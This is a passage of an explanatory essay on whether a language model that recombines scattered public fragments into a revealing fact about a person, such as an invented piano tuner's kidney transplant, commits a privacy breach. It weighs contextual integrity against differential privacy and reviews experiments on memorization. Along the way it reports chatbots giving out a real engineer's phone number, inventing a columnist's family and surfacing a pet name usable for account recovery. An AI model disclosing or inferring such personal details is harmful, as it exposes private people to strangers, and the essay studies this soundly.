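# Is Personal Data That an AI Model Recombines a Privacy Breach?

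## What recombined personal data is

Recombined personal data is true information about a real person that an AI model assembles from separate fragments, where no single source states it in that form. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can do this because developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web and a good deal of it about private people. Privacy researchers have mostly studied whether models repeat their training text. But a model can also combine facts from three harmless pages into one revealing sentence without repeating the text of any page, and this may expose the person just as much.

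### How models come to produce facts about people

A language model processes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given the pieces so far, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the piece that came next in the collected text, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make that piece slightly more likely. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are not a collection of stored documents, and nothing in an answer marks which parts come from a document in the training text.

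Staufer and Morehouse (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that people shared some of the training text by accident, temporarily, or with different expectations of privacy. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that several developers use for training.

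If a sentence appears often enough in the training data, training can push the probability of each of its pieces close to one. These probabilities multiply, so a model reproduces a 20-piece sentence in full about 82% of the time if each piece has a probability of 0.99, but only about once in a million times if each has a probability of 0.5. Text that a model can reproduce word for word, or nearly so, is called memorized data. Mireshghallah and Li argue that the danger is small for text that appeared fewer than four times in the first, broad stage of training. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model by training it repeatedly on a much smaller dataset.

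Learning to predict text well also involves learning regularities that no single page states. For example, spelling habits are associated with countries, job titles with ages, and a remark about a tram line with a particular city. A model can use these regularities to produce inferred data, which is information about a person that is derived from other information, not supplied by the person or recorded by observation. Recombining personal data normally involves some inference, because the fragments have to be connected. But plenty of inferred data involves no recombination, as when a model guesses a writer's home town from one paragraph.

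Extraction tests are the standard way to check a model for memorized data. A tester prompts the model and counts outputs that match its training text. The tester might enter the first half of a page from the training set and compare the model's continuation with the second half, or try to elicit rare strings that the model would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Formal measures differ in how closely the output must match, but all of them require a text to compare it with.

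### Five answers about one person

Suppose Ruth Aldermoor, an invented person, tunes pianos in Galway, Ireland. She is not a public figure, and only a few web pages mention her. Someone asks a chatbot about her five times and gets five different answers.

One answer is "Ruth Aldermoor has looked after the hall's three grand pianos since 2009." A Galway concert hall has that sentence on its staff page, and several listings sites have copied it. The model has reproduced memorized data. Anyone can easily find the wording with a search engine, but finding it does not prove that the model memorized it, because a chatbot with web access might have fetched the page. An observer would need the training text or a record of the search to tell which happened.

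On another day the answer is "Ruth Aldermoor has had a kidney transplant." This is true, and no page says so. The hall's staff page names her as its piano tuner. A local newspaper's report on a charity run mentions, without a name, that the hall's piano tuner ran with fellow patients from the hospital's Thursday clinic. The hospital's own site explains that the Thursday clinic sees only people with transplanted kidneys. Put together, the three pages yield the fact, which makes it recombined personal data. An observer who searches for Ruth's name and the word "transplant" finds nothing and may well decide that the model made it up. Ruth knows at once that it is true, but she cannot tell how the chatbot arrived at it either. (How often real models manage such a join is a matter for experiment.)

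"Ruth Aldermoor was brought up Catholic" is also true. No page mentions her religion, but most people in Ireland had a Catholic upbringing, and the model had information about her town. A base-rate guess like this one is right because the statement is common among similar people, not because the model learned about that person. An observer can't identify the guess from a single answer. If they can question the model further, a decent check is to ask the same thing about a dozen made-up residents of Galway. If the model describes them all as Catholic, its answer about Ruth carries little information about her.

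Staufer and Morehouse made this kind of comparison when they probed eight models about famous people and invented people. With ordinary people, it is harder to tell knowledge from guessing. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave 11 of 50 personal attributes of everyday EU residents with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair color and languages spoken. A name and a country are often enough to guess these. They note that the model also got blue eyes right, although brown is the most common eye color worldwide. This is weaker evidence against guessing than it seems, because the participants lived in the EU and blue eyes are common in parts of Europe. The researchers also warn that such a probe may pick up knowledge, plausible inference or arbitrary output.

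When a user asks the chatbot how to reach Ruth, it gives a number in the Irish mobile format, but the number belongs to a retired bus driver in Cork. Phone companies have assigned so many of the valid combinations that an invented number will often reach somebody. A caller can therefore learn that the number isn't Ruth's, but not whether the model invented it or took it from a page about something else.

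This uncertainty arose in the case of Fernando, a Spanish engineer. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reports that he received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach businesses including an online pharmacy and a bicycle shop. The pharmacy's customer sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Another person got the number from ChatGPT. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), experts disagreed about the cause. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, suggested that the models might have generated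 it without such a source, because the digits they produce are not evenly random and some combinations recur. Google said it might be a hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in fact. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing. Pure accident is less plausible because two companies' models gave the same number, but either a shared source or a shared bias toward certain digits would explain the match.

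The last answer mixes correct and incorrect details: "Ruth Aldermoor tunes pianos in Galway, trained in Vienna and has a husband who plays the cello." Her trade and her city are right, but Vienna has no particular source, and the cellist is married to another woman with a similar name. The same thing happened to Fintan O'Toole (2025), a columnist for *The Irish Times*, when Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT gave him wives and daughters he has never had. Some of them were the real family of the actor Peter O'Toole. Readers who know the columnist can easily tell which details are false, but a stranger has to check each one, and the correct details make the rest more believable. Details can also be genuine but out of date, like the contact details a journalist describes getting back in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026).

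### Where the fragments lie

The three pages behind Ruth's transplant could lie in different places, and the sentence on the screen would read the same.

The sources could all be in the training data. The model would then connect them from its weights, without opening any page. If the newspaper took its report down the next day, the weights would not change.

A fragment could also be in the user's prompt. For example, someone pastes in the newspaper report and asks who the piano tuner is, and the model supplies the name from training. The prompt here includes uploaded files, the earlier conversation and whatever the chatbot has stored from previous ones. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, describes how systems like ChatGPT keep details from past chats and build them into a profile of the user. A chatbot could therefore use a remark that Ruth's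 neighbor typed in March to answer a question he asks in June. Many chatbots let users view and delete these stored memories, but Staufer and Morehouse observe that such settings do not affect what the underlying model learned in training.

The fragments could also be on pages that the chatbot fetches by web search during the conversation. Mireshghallah and Li show a case in which ChatGPT's deep research feature, which runs many searches and writes up the results, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Pet names matter because websites ask for them in security questions for password recovery. An observer has the best chance of detecting recombination in this case, since chatbots often list the pages they used. Even so, a list of three links would not show that none of the pages mentions the transplant.

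Mireshghallah and Li sort the data around language models in much the same way, into user interactions, retrieved material and public data, though their retrieved material also includes sources such as company databases. They report that by September 2025 all the major providers had moved to collecting consumers' conversations for training unless the user opted out, so data can move between categories, and a prompt from one year can be training data the next.

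Their list of privacy incidents distinguishes regurgitation (outputting memorized data) from inferring attributes and from aggregation (gathering scattered details about a person). But it links aggregation to live web search, and has no separate entry for facts that a model pieces together from its training pages. The closest match is what they call semantic leakage, where a model reveals the content of training text without its wording, and they classify this as regurgitation.

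### Two meanings of "breach"

In everyday speech, a privacy breach happens whenever information about a person reaches people who should not have it. The theory of contextual integrity makes this idea stricter by holding that privacy fails when information flows against the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) uses the phrase in the everyday sense. It is a machine-written entry in the organization's incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official views. In the incident, a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's number. The entry describes a malfunction and mentions no intruder or stolen file.

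European law uses a narrower term, "personal data", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The GDPR governs how such data is handled by organizations in the European Union, and by those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behavior there.

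The EDPB's *Personal data breaches*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes a personal data breach under the GDPR as a security incident that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must notify the authority of some breaches within 72 hours. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a lawyer's explainer, says that unlawful processing without a security incident is not a personal data breach. A company can therefore violate the GDPR without having had a personal data breach, even if a newspaper calls the violation a "privacy breach".

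### What turns on the answer

So when a chatbot tells a stranger about Ruth's transplant, has it breached her privacy, and in which sense of the word?

The answer determines what Ruth can ask for. The GDPR gives people rights to have their data corrected or erased, and Petrini pointed Fernando to those rights as a way to get his number removed. A phone number is at least a definite thing to remove, but Ruth would be asking a company to erase a sentence that isn't in any record or on any page. People do seem to want this kind of power. In Staufer and Morehouse's research, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

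The developer needs to know whether a breach has started a 72-hour deadline, whether it has handled data unlawfully without a breach, or whether its product only gives unwelcome answers. Choosing a repair is also difficult. Dropping the concert hall's staff page from the next training run would remove a page that did no harm by itself. An output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights, would need a description of what to block, which in this case is the secret itself.

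An extraction test on the five answers about Ruth would count only the sentence about the grand pianos as a hit. The transplant and the bus driver's phone number would both score zero. Staufer and Morehouse find that most evaluations of personal data in language models emphasize word-for-word extraction, and the wider research leans the same way. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and classed 48.4% of them as work on training data leakage. Attribute inference, aggregation and leaks through AI agents together made up less than 8%. A tester who reports a low match rate may have measured it accurately, but how much we can learn from that rate about Ruth's privacy depends on how the sentence about her kidney is counted.

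## Two theories of when information about a person is disclosed

Whether the sentence about Ruth's kidney counts as a disclosure depends on what disclosure means. People who study privacy in language models mainly use two theories, which can give different results for the same answer. Contextual integrity is about whether the information traveled in a way that the norms of its original setting allow. Differential privacy is about whether Ruth's data affected the answer, so we ask whether the model would have given much the same one if her data had never been in the training set.

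### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) set out to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people are not keeping secrets. She argued that each social setting has norms about what information is appropriate to gather there and how it may spread. She built on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that society has separate "spheres", each with its own rules for distributing goods, so that money should not buy a court verdict. In the same way, information that is harmless in one setting can do an injustice in another.

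Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) defines privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information. It rejects two popular definitions, that privacy is a right to control information about oneself and that it is a right to restrict other people's access to it. On this view, a patient who describes a rash to a doctor loses no privacy, and neither does a taxpayer who reports a salary to the tax office.

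Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information with five parameters. The first three are the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about), each acting in a social role such as doctor, employer or friend. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for sale or because the law requires it. A description that omits any of the five is ambiguous, and a change in any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because the people being filmed can no longer see who is looking at them. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who say that passers-by could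 already see those people.

To judge a new practice, an evaluator first compares it with the settled norms of the context. If a parameter has the wrong value, as when a priest repeats a confession to a third party, the evaluator presumes that the flow violates privacy. This presumption can be overturned, because some new flows are beneficial and some old norms are bad. The evaluator therefore also asks who gains and who loses, how the flow affects wider values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it helps or hinders the purposes of the context. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, and health care will become less effective for everybody. Nissenbaum accepts that the same reasoning sometimes counts against the patient, as when health officials need a patient's information to stop an infection from spreading but the patient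 would rather keep it private.

### Ruth's three pages

The hospital's page about its Thursday clinic only describes a service, so it has no subject. The other two pages and the chatbot's answer compare as follows.

| Parameter | Hall's staff page | Newspaper report | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The concert hall | The newspaper | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | Concertgoers and musicians | Local readers | Anyone who types her name |
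| Subject | Ruth, as a piano tuner | An unnamed runner | Ruth, as a patient |
| Information type | Her job | Taking part in a charity run | Medical history |
| Transmission principle | Publicity, with her knowledge | Local news, without her name | On request, without her knowledge |

Both pages look proper, but the answer looks improper because the settled norm is that a patient's medical history passes in confidence to the people who treat her, or to friends she chooses to tell. The answer still looks improper when its effects are considered. The stranger satisfies some curiosity, while Ruth may lose a client or pay more for insurance without ever learning why. Other transplant patients may also decide it is safer to stay out of charity runs.

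The verdict could change with a different recipient. If Ruth collapsed at work and a paramedic asked the chatbot about her, the same sentence could be useful, because people with transplanted kidneys take drugs that suppress the immune system. The norms of emergency care allow this flow of information. A rule that blocked every mention of Ruth's health would withhold it from the paramedic as well as the stranger.

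It is harder to say what anyone should have done earlier. The reporter who wrote "Thursday clinic" had no reason to see a medical fact in the phrase. Nissenbaum describes a more extreme form of this problem in what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and location coordinates. People have norms about information they understand, and they don't yet understand a raw signal. A newspaper phrase means much more to them than a mouse click, but nobody could apply a medical norm to this one before the hospital's page gave it a medical meaning.

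### Harmless facts that add up

Nissenbaum (1998) rejected the assumption that a collection of facts can't violate privacy if none of its parts does. A developer might rely on this assumption to object that the model used only public pages. In a 2019 article, Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a man greets the priest and reveals that he was that first person. Any guest who heard both remarks knows that the man is a murderer, although neither speaker said so.

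Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which higher-order data feeds on lower-order data. Her best-known example is the department store Target, which analyzed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. She argues that the resulting flow of information should be evaluated independently of the reasoning that produced it, whereas companies tend to assume that if they hold purchase records legitimately, they may infer whatever they can from them. Norms for information about toiletry purchases don't automatically govern information about pregnancy just because someone can calculate one from the other. She also compares such inferences to a fertilizer bomb, whose ingredients are all harmless on their own.

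The comparison also supports tighter limits on lower-order data, which she thinks can be reasonable. In 2011, for example, the US government proposed making people register if they bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate. For Ruth, a similar limit would mean asking newspapers to leave out the names of clinics. But almost any detail could reveal something about a person when combined with another page, so it is difficult to see where such a rule would stop.

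American law has a version of this idea. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove treats aggregation as a privacy problem in its own right. People give out details separately and expect limits on what anybody knows about them. A compiled profile upsets that expectation because it can reveal things that the separate details did not.

The US Supreme Court had relied on similar reasoning in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, many of which are already public somewhere in the files of a court or police station. The Court let the FBI withhold it. The justices saw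 a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher could find around the country and a computerized summary in one place, and they recognized a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered originals. (Europe's highest court reasoned along similar lines about searches for a person's name in *Google Spain* in 2014.)

This ruling interprets an exemption in a statute about government records, so it does not bind a chatbot company. It also concerned a simpler kind of compilation, because every entry on a rap sheet names the person and repeats something an official had already written down, whereas none of the three pages mentioned Ruth's transplant. Still, if compiling stated facts can invade privacy, it is hard to explain why combining them to reveal an unstated medical fact would not.

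### Neither shown nor inferable

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues apply contextual integrity to language models and arrive at a very strict standard. They argue that a model should be called "privacy-preserving" only if a user's data can never appear "(or be inferable)" outside the context where the user expected it to appear. The standard covers Ruth's transplant because it includes data that can be inferred.

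The main example is a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. If the developer deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, Bob's conversation with Charlie still reveals it. A filter for names and numbers would not recognize the custody question as sensitive. Information can also remain sensitive when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for about a year before they published.

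Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. They distinguish this from text that is merely accessible, such as the contact details that a software developer posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and that researchers later extracted from a model. The distinction is a good one, but this restriction would not have helped Ruth. The hall, the newspaper and the hospital all meant their pages for the public, so a model trained only on such text could still combine the information on those pages.

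"Inferable" is also too broad if taken literally, because it would cover even the base-rate guess about Ruth's Catholic upbringing. The standard needs a threshold for how confident and specific an inference must be. Without a threshold, almost any well-informed model would fail the standard.

### Objections to contextual integrity

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody has settled what social role a chatbot plays. The norms for librarians, private detectives, gossiping neighbors and search engines conflict. A librarian who fetches three pages on request has done nothing wrong, but we might think worse of a detective who read the same pages to discover someone's illness. Nissenbaum concedes that it may be impossible to find settled norms for some new flows, but replies that the evaluator can still map the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This works well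 enough for the transplant, because medical norms are strong whoever the sender is, but less well for a hobby or a former address, where two careful evaluators could easily disagree.

Critics also object to her presumption in favor of settled norms, since some norms are settled only because they suit powerful people. She hopes the later steps of the evaluation will expose those cases. The legal article *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) argues that the theory's complexity favors well-funded corporations in court.

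Another group of critics accepts the theory but objects to how computer scientists use it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, checked nine works on language models against four tenets drawn from Nissenbaum: that privacy is appropriate flow, that norms determine what is appropriate, that a flow has five parameters, and that the norms need ethical evaluation. Seven of the nine used all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow in Nissenbaum's sense, and none satisfied the tenets about norms.

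The usual shortcut is to substitute something else for a norm. Several of the works used statutes, although it can be legal to photograph a stranger on a train and still violate the stranger's privacy. Others used survey answers, which record preferences rather than norms. Patients might well prefer that doctors never report infectious diseases, but the norm that requires reporting serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also point out that a model's judgment about whether a flow is appropriate can change when a tester rewords the question. They still see some value in the earlier work, but their criticism means that a score from a benchmark built on contextual integrity may measure only how often a model departs from a statute or a survey.

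### The counterfactual account

Differential privacy avoids norms altogether. Cynthia Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes it as a promise to each person in a database that taking part will not affect them, for better or worse, whatever other information is available. She defines it with an inequality:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are datasets that are identical except that one has a single extra record. K is a procedure that takes a dataset, makes random choices and produces an output. For a chatbot, we can think of K as the whole process of training a model and drawing an answer from it. S is any set of possible outputs, such as all answers that contain Ruth's phone number, and Pr[K(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the output falls in that set. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to that power. The inequality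 must hold for every such pair of datasets, whichever of the two is called D, and for every set S.

A small ε therefore means that one record can barely change the probability of any output. At ε = 0 it has no effect, so the output carries no information about anyone's data. At ε = 0.1 one record can raise the probability of an output by about 10%, at ε = 1 it can multiply it by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because privacy losses add up as a person's data is used in more analyses.

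*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works in a real language model. Google trained the model, which has a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. During training, a program computes the change that each piece of text would make to the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the effect of any one piece hard to detect. The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the weights. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this immunity to later processing among the definition's basic properties. Because of it, a guarantee about training also covers a chatbot's answers.

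Two invented cases show what the inequality measures. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that Ruth spent ten years in a piano workshop in Utrecht and asks what languages she speaks. Suppose the chatbot says "she speaks Dutch" with probability 0.80 if a page about Ruth was in the training data and 0.78 if it was not. The ratio is 1.03. The inequality must also hold for the opposite output, because S can be any set. The probability of not saying it is 0.20 with her page and 0.22 without, a ratio of 1.10. Both ratios fit within an ε of about 0.1. The model nearly always infers the answer from general facts about people who live in Utrecht, so Ruth's page has disclosed almost nothing.

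Now suppose the user asks for her phone number, and the model gives it correctly with probability 0.30. Without the page that contains it, the probability would be, say, one in 100 million, the chance of guessing eight digits blindly. Her page has therefore multiplied the probability by 30 million, which is possible only if ε is above 17. With ε = 1, the probability could be at most 2.7 in 100 million.

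These probabilities account for randomness in training as well as in the choice of words, so nobody can determine them from a single conversation. To measure them directly, a developer would have to train many models with Ruth's page and many without it. The comparison with a dozen made-up residents of Galway is an easier but rough substitute.

### Is inference a privacy violation?

Defenders of differential privacy do not treat a correct guess about a person as a privacy violation in itself. Dwork explains why with the example of Mary, a smoker. A medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. The study has harmed her, but it would have harmed her just as much if she had not taken part, because the harm comes from the finding. The finding may also persuade her to stop smoking. If we called this a privacy violation, the only way to protect Mary would be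 to prevent medical research.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that comparing what an observer believes about a person before and after seeing an output is too broad a measure of disclosure, because everything the observer learns would count as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Encryption avoids this problem because the sender wants one reader to learn everything and everyone else to learn nothing. Dwork notes that with published statistics, the honest reader and the snoop may be the same person.

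The dispute became concrete when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues tested a method that predicts people's race and ethnicity from their surnames and where they live. For about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, they found its predictions as accurate with the new protections as with the older data, and concluded that the protections might not be universal. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) answered that the result showed the system working as intended. They argued that the prediction is about the relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so it can change when someone moves across the country, even though they are still the same person.

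We can use this to sort the answers about Ruth. If a user changes her city from Galway to Oslo in the question, the guess about a Catholic upbringing should change too, but the answer about the transplant should stay the same because it depends on pages about her in particular. The hospital's page has the same role in her case as the cancer study has in Mary's. It states a general rule about Thursday patients, which reveals something about Ruth only because two other pages identify her as one of them.

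Several researchers reject the exemption for inference. *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Han and Wang) studies what it calls non-independent reasoning, which means learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. It argues that an accurate enough inference of this kind can disclose private information about an individual, even when every published answer satisfies differential privacy. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) examines data about connected people, such as relatives or friends. When their records are correlated, an observer can learn far more about one person than one would expect from ε, because the others' records also contain information about that person.

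Bun and colleagues are right that we can't treat all learning about populations as an attack, but their argument is weaker when a pattern is so precise that it amounts to knowledge of one person. A stranger who reads that Ruth has a 70% chance of having had a Catholic upbringing learns about Ireland, but one who reads that she is 98% likely to be pregnant, based on her shopping, learns about her. This is true even if the program learned the pattern entirely from other women. Differential privacy limits what the program can reveal about those other women, but it doesn't protect the shopping list that somebody types in, or the fragments about Ruth in a user's prompt or on a page that the chatbot fetches.

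### When her facts lie in several documents

Dwork's definition assumes a database with one row for each person, but facts about Ruth are spread over pages that other people wrote, so the developer has to decide what counts as a record. Sinha and colleagues use sequences of 1,024 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), so their guarantee covers adding or removing one such sequence. Brown and colleagues prefer to treat everything one user wrote as a single record, but they think even this protects too little, since other people write about us. It would not help Ruth, because she wrote none of the three pages.

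If her facts are in k documents, the protection is weaker. Removing one document changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most exp(ε), so removing all k changes it by a factor of at most exp(kε). With ε = 1, one document could multiply the probability of a revealing answer by at most 2.7, but five together could multiply it by up to exp(5), about 148, without violating the guarantee.

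How much this matters depends on how the fragments fit together. Suppose a model that had never seen the newspaper report would say in one of every 2,000 answers that Ruth has had a kidney transplant. If the report appears only once in the training data and the join depends on it, removing that one document brings the probability back to one in 2,000. A guarantee with ε = 1 then limits the probability with the report included to about 2.7 in 2,000, however many pages mention her job. A join that depends on every fragment is therefore as well protected as its rarest fragment.

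But suppose five news sites carried the report. Removing one copy makes little difference, and we have to remove all five to get back to one in 2,000. The limit rises to 148 in 2,000, or about 7%. With ε = 2, the calculation gives a number above 100%, so it sets no limit. The guarantee therefore protects least against recombination when the fragments overlap or repeat each other, as they often do on the web.

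VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2. (It also has an extra allowance, δ, of about one in nine billion, which these calculations leave out.) Sinha and colleagues say that repeated sequences count as separate records, and that their sampling could include one document up to seven times. For a page with seven copies, the factor is e to the fourteenth power, about 1.2 million. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement gives the same caveat, that if many training sequences contain information relevant to a fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. A phone number is safer than a medical fact because it starts from a much lower probability. If a blind guess succeeds once in 100 million tries, the limit passes 0.30 only when at least nine sequences contain the number.

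All these figures are worst-case limits, and real models may stay far below them. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on facts about the capitals of fictional places. Some facts appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, and others up to 60 times per pass. Without added noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. If each copy counts as a record, 60 copies at ε = 13 give a factor with more than 300 digits, which is too large to guarantee any protection, yet the model still did not learn the facts.

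That is encouraging for private people mentioned on only a few pages, but it calls for caution because the experiment repeated a complete fact and did not ask a model to join fragments, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. VaultGemma also shows that a model can still learn facts at ε = 2 if enough text supports them. Sinha and colleagues report that it answered 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, against 40% for a similar Google model without the protection.

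The noise also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues had both models write encyclopedia articles about AI topics and checked each claim automatically. About 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for the unprotected model. Models with differential privacy made false statements about what they had failed to learn, instead of just leaving it out. A developer who uses this method to protect Ruth's real phone number may therefore cause more strangers to contact the bus driver in Cork.

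### Where the two accounts agree and where they split

Under both theories, disclosing Ruth's phone number is wrong if it comes from a private page that leaked into the training data, because her data caused the answer and the number has reached people who should not have it. Under either theory, she has little reason to complain if the model says "she speaks Dutch". The theories also lead to the same conclusion about the transplant when the model combines pages from its training data, as long as it is compared with a model that saw none of the pages about her. But that comparison requires someone to recognize that a newspaper report is about Ruth even though it names no one. Brown and colleagues describe this as the ideal, with privacy guaranteed for each secret instead of each record, but doubt that anyone can achieve it for ordinary language.

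The two theories give different results for the sentence about the three grand pianos. A model would almost never produce it without the staff page and its copies, so by the counterfactual test it reveals a great deal about Ruth's data. By the norms of her trade, it is an advertisement, and the hall would be pleased to see it repeated. A developer who reduced every such influence would make the chatbot worse at answering questions that Ruth wants people to ask.

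The two theories disagree in the opposite direction when the user supplies the fragments. Suppose a neighbor pastes in the newspaper report and the staff page, and the model adds what it learned in training about the Thursday clinic. A model trained on nothing about Ruth would give the same answer, so under the counterfactual test, no training data has been disclosed. But the neighbor still learns about her transplant, and that flow violates contextual integrity as it did before.

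The guess about Ruth's religion is the hardest to classify. Her data had no effect on it, so it passes the counterfactual test. But for Nissenbaum, the method of inference doesn't determine whether a flow of information is appropriate, and many settings have strict norms about religion. A stranger who understands that the chatbot is guessing learns nothing about Ruth in particular, but one who takes the guess for a fact may treat her as if it were true.

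## Experiments on how models assemble facts from fragments

Researchers who control a model's training text know what it contains, so they can make the counterfactual comparison directly. They can include the fragments, leave out the complete fact and see whether the model still produces it. They can also train a second model from scratch without a particular text and compare it with the first. However, most of the people in these experiments are invented, and most of the models are small.

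### Near-copies that reinforce a passage

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, studied the effect of training a model on many slightly different versions of one passage. They generated passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to add each one, along with a set of altered copies, to the training data. They then trained four existing models further on this data (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B), each with roughly one to three billion weights.

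To measure memorization, the researchers used membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The more reliably this works, the more strongly the model has memorized the text. They repeated the experiment with exact copies so they could express each altered copy's effect on memorization as a fraction of an exact copy's.

A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. When the researchers cut passages into 20-token chunks and put a random token between them, the copies were worth 0.83. Scattering the same chunks separately across the training data lowered the value to 0.48, so the model was linking nearby chunks despite the random tokens between them.

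The experiment shows that altered copies of a passage help a model memorize it, which is narrower than the name "mosaic memory" suggests. Every set of altered copies came with one exact copy, so the model had seen the whole passage at least once. The altered copies helped mainly through shared wording. Paraphrases were worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and they were worth more when they shared more word sequences with the original. Ruth's three pages share hardly any wording, so mosaic memory can't explain how a model would connect them.

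It is more relevant to the sentence about the three grand pianos, which several listings sites have copied, perhaps with small changes. Developers often delete repeated text from training data to limit memorization. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens that had already been cleaned this way. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times and found around 4,000 further near-copies of each, within 14 edits of the original. If the effects add up, 4,000 near-copies at 0.6 each would contribute as much to memorization as 2,400 exact copies. Deleting any repeated run of 50 tokens, a common rule, would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. These counts are extrapolated from 5% of the dataset, and they describe text that was heavily repeated to begin with, unlike most pages about private people.

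In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an article from the researchers' university, Ntumba (2026) applies the finding to a team working on a confidential project. One member asks a chatbot to improve an email summary, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points. Ntumba says the model could memorize the content these prompts share, even though each prompt is different. This claim goes further than the experiment supports. Paraphrases had a fairly weak effect, and three such documents would probably share less wording than a paraphrase does with its original. The prompts would also have to end up in training data.

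### Text that survives its own removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can complete text that has been deleted from their training data. They trained models with the same design as GPT-2, from about 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test. The new model completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

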